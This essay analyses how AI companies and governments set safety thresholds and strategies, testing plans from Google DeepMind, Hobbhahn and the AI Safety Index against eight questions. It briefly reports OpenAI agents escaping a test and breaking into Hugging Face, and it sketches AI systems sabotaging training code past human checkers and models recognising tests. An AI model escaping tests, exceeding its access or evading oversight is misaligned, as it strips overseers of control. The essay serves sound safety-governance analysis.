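As supporters of thresholds argue, people can agree on them without agreeing on dates, but preparing the safeguards still requires some idea of dates. Anthropic had classifiers for biological weapons ready in 2025 because it had built them in advance. Protection against the best-equipped state hackers could take years, so a company that starts work on it after reaching the research threshold will probably be too late.

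The more common criticism is that companies change their thresholds when they get close to them. Some changes are a sign of learning. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the level it had first set for a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently didn't justify stronger safeguards, and that reaching it would lead to further tests instead. Anthropic has also made its framework stricter in places. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports.

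Companies seem to have kept the commitments that required smaller sacrifices. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their promises about biological weapons when this meant adding classifiers and security. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it, and pausing could have meant losing its place among the leaders. The delays of autumn 2026 show that both companies will sometimes make large sacrifices, but each chose when to slow down and for how long. A government can therefore expect company thresholds to produce useful warnings and safeguards that require little sacrifice, but shouldn't rely on them to make a company stop.

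Companies could make their revisions easier to trust by applying stricter rules immediately and looser rules only to models whose training begins after the change. Under this policy, Claude Opus 4 would have needed protection against sophisticated insiders, and METR would have judged the July 2026 models by the definition Anthropic had set in April.

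## Judging whether a strategy is specific enough to act on

Rules for revising a threshold are of little use unless the threshold is part of a strategy that somebody could carry out. Almost nothing a company did could show that it had broken a promise such as "We will invest in safety as systems advance," an invented example that resembles many real statements. Several writers have proposed criteria for distinguishing such statements from usable strategies, and auditors have applied similar criteria to AI companies and government agencies.

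### Published criteria for a strategy

The management scholar Richard Rumelt, in *Good Strategy Bad Strategy* (2011), argues that a good strategy has three parts. A *diagnosis* explains what the problem is and which part of it matters most. A *guiding policy* is the overall approach to that problem, and choosing one means giving up others. *Coherent actions* carry out the policy and support one another. Rumelt complains that many so-called strategies are only lists of goals. "Reduce the risk from AI", for example, is a goal. A diagnosis might be that staff can no longer check the research their AI systems do, and a guiding policy might be to let AI do no more research than people can check.

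The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published six characteristics of a good national strategy in 2004, when it was reviewing strategies against terrorism. A strategy should cover:

- its purpose, its scope and how officials developed it;
- the problem and the risks;
- goals, activities and measures of performance;
- the resources it needs and where to direct them;
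- which organisations do what, and how they coordinate;
- how it fits with other strategies and how agencies will carry it out.

GAO emphasises money and the division of work more than Rumelt does. This makes sense because a chief executive can usually move staff and budgets, while a national strategy depends on agencies that don't control one another.

Convergence Analysis requires a theory of victory to be plausible, guide action and keep lowering the risk, and these three conditions also work as criteria for strategies. Convergence Analysis thinks such theories may be more useful than threat models for evaluating strategies, since it is easier to design a strategy to achieve one outcome than to avoid many. The last condition, sustainability, makes a large difference to the total risk. A constant yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent over a century. If the yearly risk instead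 starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the total is about 9.5 per cent and hardly grows after that.

Taken literally, sustainability is too strict a condition, because it would rule out a constant risk of one in a million a year, which adds up to only 0.01 per cent over a century. Convergence Analysis also accepts that a sustainable plan may be harder to carry out, and that an organisation might sensibly start with an easier one to gain time. It should then say when the temporary plan will end and what will replace it.

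In a later post, Convergence Analysis argued that work on AI governance should start from an "endgame", a state in which the risk is negligible either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, adds in its notes on the post that the strategy should work in a range of scenarios.

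In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. He asked what that plan should contain, assuming no scientific breakthroughs in safety, no treaties or major new laws, and no company willing to stop racing.

On these assumptions, Hobbhahn thought the plan had to achieve at least two things. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to protect its models from most state hackers. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming against its developers. Some of the proposals included figures. One was that companies should accept up to double the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones, to keep their models' reasoning readable.

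The draft was specific enough to draw precise objections, which a promise to invest in safety could not have done. Hobbhahn called it far from sufficient and pointed out a contradiction, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay double. Readers found other gaps. The draft gave governments almost no role, included little on how to align a model in the first place, and ended with the first trustworthy system, without covering what happens once other developers steal or reproduce it.

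### Eight questions and one sentence

These proposals overlap enough to suggest eight working questions about any strategy:

1. Which threat is it meant to reduce?
2. By what causal path would that threat do harm?
3. Who acts?
4. With what resources?
5. On what trigger?
6. How will anyone measure success?
7. What does the strategy rule out?
8. What would make the organisation drop it?

Rumelt's diagnosis covers the threat and its path, and his guiding policy determines what the strategy rules out. Responsibilities, resources and measures come mainly from GAO. Hobbhahn ties protections to levels of AI capability, so reaching a level triggers the corresponding protections. The last question is included because few strategies work in every scenario, so an organisation needs a way to notice when it is in one where its strategy fails.

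The next table rewrites "We will invest in safety as systems advance" for a hypothetical company whose AI systems help build their successors. All the details are invented.

| Question | The rewritten commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | AI systems that do our research could sabotage the training of the next model. |
| Path | They write more changes to our training code than staff can check. A harmful change gets through, and the next model learns to hide its goals. |
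| Who acts | The head of safety, who can stop a training run without the chief executive's approval. |
| Resources | Forty engineers who only check AI-written changes. Each can check 50 a week. |
| Trigger | AI systems submit more changes in a week than the engineers can check. We then accept no new ones until the backlog is gone. |
| Success | Every three months, outsiders hide 100 harmful changes among the real ones. The engineers must find at least 90. |
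| Ruled out | Training a model with unchecked code, even if a competitor is about to overtake us. |
| Reason to drop it | The engineers find fewer than 70 of the hidden changes in two tests in a row. We then stop using AI on training code until we have a better way to check it. |

People can now check the answers against each other. The engineers can handle 2,000 changes a week. If AI systems currently submit 1,600, and that number doubles every four months, the company will reach its trigger in less than six weeks. It should find out immediately whether its managers are prepared to stop accepting changes at that point or to hire more engineers before then.

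The measure of success also turns out to be weaker than it looks. Suppose the engineers find 90 per cent of harmful changes, and an AI system makes three. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

if the engineers' chance of finding each one is independent. The real figure could well be higher, because a capable system might hide its changes better than the outsiders hide theirs. A director who learns this may decide that 90 is too low a target, or that human checking can't be the only defence.

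A specific strategy can still be bad. It may address the wrong threat, or respond to the right threat with a measure that doesn't work. MIRI's draft treaty sets exact limits on training, for instance, although its drafters acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The eight questions only help people tell whether they could check a strategy and catch its mistakes.

### Google DeepMind's technical plan

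In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper on preventing severe harm from AI that performs about as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as a starting point for conversations with the rest of the industry. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommended it as the best account of their safety team's overall vision. It is therefore fair to test the 2025 paper, although it was never meant to be a complete company strategy.

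| Question | Google DeepMind's 2025 plan |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | Clear: severe harm from misuse and misalignment. The paper also names mistakes and structural risks but concentrates on the other two. |
| Path | Fairly clear: people misuse a model's dangerous abilities, or a misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions. |
| Who acts | The developer, with no named decision-maker |
| Resources | No budget or staffing |
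| Trigger | Mostly left to the company's separate safety framework |
| Success | Partly clear: a safety case shows that the model can't do the harm, or that safeguards would catch it. |
| Ruled out | No firm limits on what the company may build or release |
| Reason to drop it | Partly clear: the paper states its assumptions, but not what the company would do if they failed. |

The plan is strongest on diagnosis and guiding policy. To guard against misalignment, developers first try to train a model that behaves well, and then surround it with security measures that limit the damage if the training has failed. A reader can therefore ask whether one cause, such as a model that recognises when people are testing it, could defeat both defences.

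The plan's stated assumptions are useful because readers can see which part to reconsider if an assumption proves wrong. According to The Decoder, the researchers see no fundamental obstacle to current methods taking AI beyond human ability, so they prepare for more capable systems. Readers would know to reconsider that preparation if current methods stalled or a new kind of AI replaced them.

The gaps concern people and power. Technical staff can reasonably leave budgets out of a research paper, but somebody else at the company then has to supply them. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The company's safety framework has also become vaguer about what would trigger a pause. In the first version, the company "would" put deployment or development on hold in certain circumstances. In the second,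 its response "may involve" doing so, and the current version contains no such commitment.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, gave up trying to reverse-engineer them completely. It turned to partial methods that it can test on measurable tasks, and explained which successes and failures had persuaded it. This is a good explanation of what would make an organisation drop a plan, but it would have been even more useful before the change, because outsiders could then have checked whether the team followed its own criteria.

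### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index applies a stricter standard to more companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators across six domains. The indicators for existential safety are the company's strategy, its monitoring of AI systems used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers.

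The institute looks for "comprehensive, concrete strategies" that companies have published for managing catastrophic risks. It divides such a strategy into three parts:

- *Alignment and control*: a detailed technical plan that is highly likely to work soon, ways to detect misaligned systems, and procedures for responding to serious warning signs.
- *The transition to AGI*: clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and a roadmap to security against terrorists and well-funded states.
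- *Government after AGI*: ways to keep superintelligence under society's control, stop insiders from using it to seize power, and share the benefits if AI replaces most workers.

This definition covers most of the eight questions, but it also covers whether the plan will work. That is a very demanding standard, because nobody has yet shown that any method can reliably control superintelligence. A company would also need numerical safeguards to get an A. None of the nine companies has published a limit on the chance that its control or alignment methods fail.

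Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade in the domain, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. The grades cover all four indicators together, and the strategies alone may have deserved lower ones. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three, which scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outsiders. The institute's list of safety research published since 2023 includes 46 works from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and nine from Meta, the next highest. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI also received some of the worst possible grades in the previous edition.

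Several reviewers criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing towards self-improving AI, and one called Anthropic's plans for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". They also criticised companies outside the leading group for having little credible strategy, or for not engaging with the problem at all. The institute thought the Chinese companies left the matter entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity".

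Some reviewers also rejected the technical methods. One argued that interpretability can't be a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", and because it focuses attention on the model's internals rather than on how people use it. Another objected to relying mainly on alignment because chatbots that encourage suicidal users or help people hack are arguably too ready to do what their users want, so making them more obedient wouldn't help.

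Detection, like a smoke alarm, helps only if somebody responds to it. It is still worth keeping in a strategy, but each method of detection needs a trigger for action and a person with authority to act. Some companies have part of this. For example, OpenAI's monitoring system reviews what its internal coding agents do and alerts the company to suspicious actions. A complete strategy would also specify which alerts stop the agents and who may restart them.

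### An audit of government risk assessments

Government agencies have had similar trouble. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US agencies to assess how the use of AI could endanger critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. The agencies had 90 days for the first round and were to repeat the exercise every year. In December 2024 GAO reported on whether they had carried out six basic activities:

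1. document their method;
2. identify how their sector uses AI;
3. identify the risks, including how likely each one is;
4. evaluate the level of risk from both its likelihood and the harm it would do;
5. identify ways to reduce the risks;
6. match each of these measures to a risk.

Although the agencies had submitted their assessments as required, none had fully carried out all six activities. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure that combined likelihood with harm. The agencies therefore couldn't properly match their proposed precautions to risks. An official might have a list of AI uses and a list of precautions, but no way to tell which precaution mattered most.

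The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things. GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance hadn't fully covered the six activities. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but the new version still didn't adequately address likelihood. GAO recommended that the department close the remaining gaps in time for the next round of assessments in January 2025, and the department agreed.

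On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had required the assessments. The audit had found a specific fault and proposed a fix, but the revocation removed the legal basis for the duty to do the work. GAO's second characteristic covers the problem and the risks, and its fifth covers who does what. A strategy also needs to cover what happens if the person who ordered it leaves office.

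### How far to trust the grades

Readers can't check how much the index's reviewers agreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each could decide how much weight to give each indicator. If three reviewers all gave a company a D+ (1.3), the published grade would be D+. It would also be D+ if they gave the company an F (0), a D (1) and a B (3), which average 1.33, even though they would then disagree seriously about whether the company has a credible strategy.

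The letter grades also depend on how the institute converts scores. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66, which is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute treats these values as lower limits and so awards a C+. That is a normal way to set grade boundaries, but rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B− and change the headline finding that no company did better than a C+. The full report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in the text for the same score of 2.28. Small changes between editions probably don't mean much.

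The evidence is mostly public, so the institute often can't tell a company with a poor strategy from one that keeps its strategy secret. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published one. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute has to assume that what companies report is true. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed security plan could help a thief. But a government can't rely on a plan it has never seen, so a low grade caused by secrecy is still useful.

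A more serious worry is that grading documents rewards companies for writing them. The Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations as ways to improve future scores with "relatively modest effort", and for DeepSeek and Mistral the first is to publish a full safety framework. A company could do that in a few weeks without changing how it develops AI. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also concern the institute's own interests. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 against developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

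Two problems that emerged soon after the index came out show what a review of documents can miss. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, largely for the breadth of its testing, but in the same month OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its tests and broke into Hugging Face. The index also cited Anthropic's classifiers as a constructive step, but in August Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and had no inside access that might have revealed either problem.

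The reviewers looked at conduct where they could. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. Publishing a safety framework evidently did little by itself to raise a company's grade in that category. xAI got a D for a published framework with no clear decision-maker, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− without publishing one.

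Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the controls they need and whose safety anyone can examine. Users can also remove controls, so an open developer's strategy should explain what happens when they do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests that the scores help customers compare how suppliers govern themselves, but don't certify that any model is safe to use.

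GAO's audit avoids some of these problems. GAO checked all the agencies' submitted assessments against the same six activities and asked the agencies to explain the gaps. But it too was examining documents, so an agency could have carried out all six activities on paper without making any power station less vulnerable.

Auditors could reduce this weakness by picking random commitments from a strategy and checking the records to see whether people kept them. At the hypothetical company, an auditor could pick ten weeks, count the AI-written changes that engineers had checked, and see whether the head of safety stopped new changes whenever the count was too high. Two auditors could do this separately and publish how often they agreed. The Future of Life Institute reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of AI companies, which could give auditors the access they need.

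### Detail and adaptability

The more detailed a strategy is, the more ways it can turn out to be wrong. A company that plans in detail for AGI in 2028 might find in 2030 that it has spent its safety budget on measures for models nobody uses. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both the probability of each timeline and how much good a strategy would do if that timeline came true.

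Suppose a detailed plan for early AGI would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if AGI came early, and do nothing otherwise. A general plan would cut the risk by 1 point in both cases. If the chance of early AGI is 30 per cent, the detailed plan is worth

0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points

and the general plan 1. Below 25 per cent, the general plan is better. A company that isn't sure whether the chance is 20 or 30 per cent might reasonably avoid committing itself to the detailed plan, and critics would then accuse it of being vague.

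The usual reply is that triggers and stated assumptions let a strategy be specific and adaptable at once. The company could follow the general plan and switch to the detailed one when an agreed sign of early AGI appears. If switching late costs a quarter of the benefit, the detailed plan would still cut the risk by 3 points, and the combination is worth

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 points

which is better than either plan alone. If the sign appears in time in only half of the cases, the value falls to 1.3. If it never does, the company is left with the general plan and its 1 point. These sums ignore the cost of preparing both plans, but they show how much the reply depends on a trigger that works.

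Stated assumptions help even when nobody has prepared a second plan. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* describes a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that breaks down five US proposals for governing AI into their assumptions about who oversees, who takes part and whether the mechanism would work. A reader who doubts one assumption can see which proposals depend on it. Similarly, Hobbhahn's draft assumes little change in how governments treat AI, so when the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, anyone using the draft knew which assumption to recheck.

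This reply works only for futures that planners have thought of, since nobody can set a trigger for something they haven't imagined. That is one reason to prefer robust strategies where they are available. People can also use adaptability as an excuse. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements because of a competitor's release has a stated trigger, but it doesn't specify how far the requirements may fall.

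A clause that allows changes should therefore be as specific as the rest of the strategy. The hypothetical company could promise that, if a competitor overtakes it, the board may lower the number of hidden changes that engineers must find from 90 to no fewer than 80, and must publish its reasons within two weeks. The company could also plan in detail for only the next six months, and set in advance the date of the next revision and the evidence it will use. It would then have to explain any earlier change, and outsiders could compare the explanation with that evidence.
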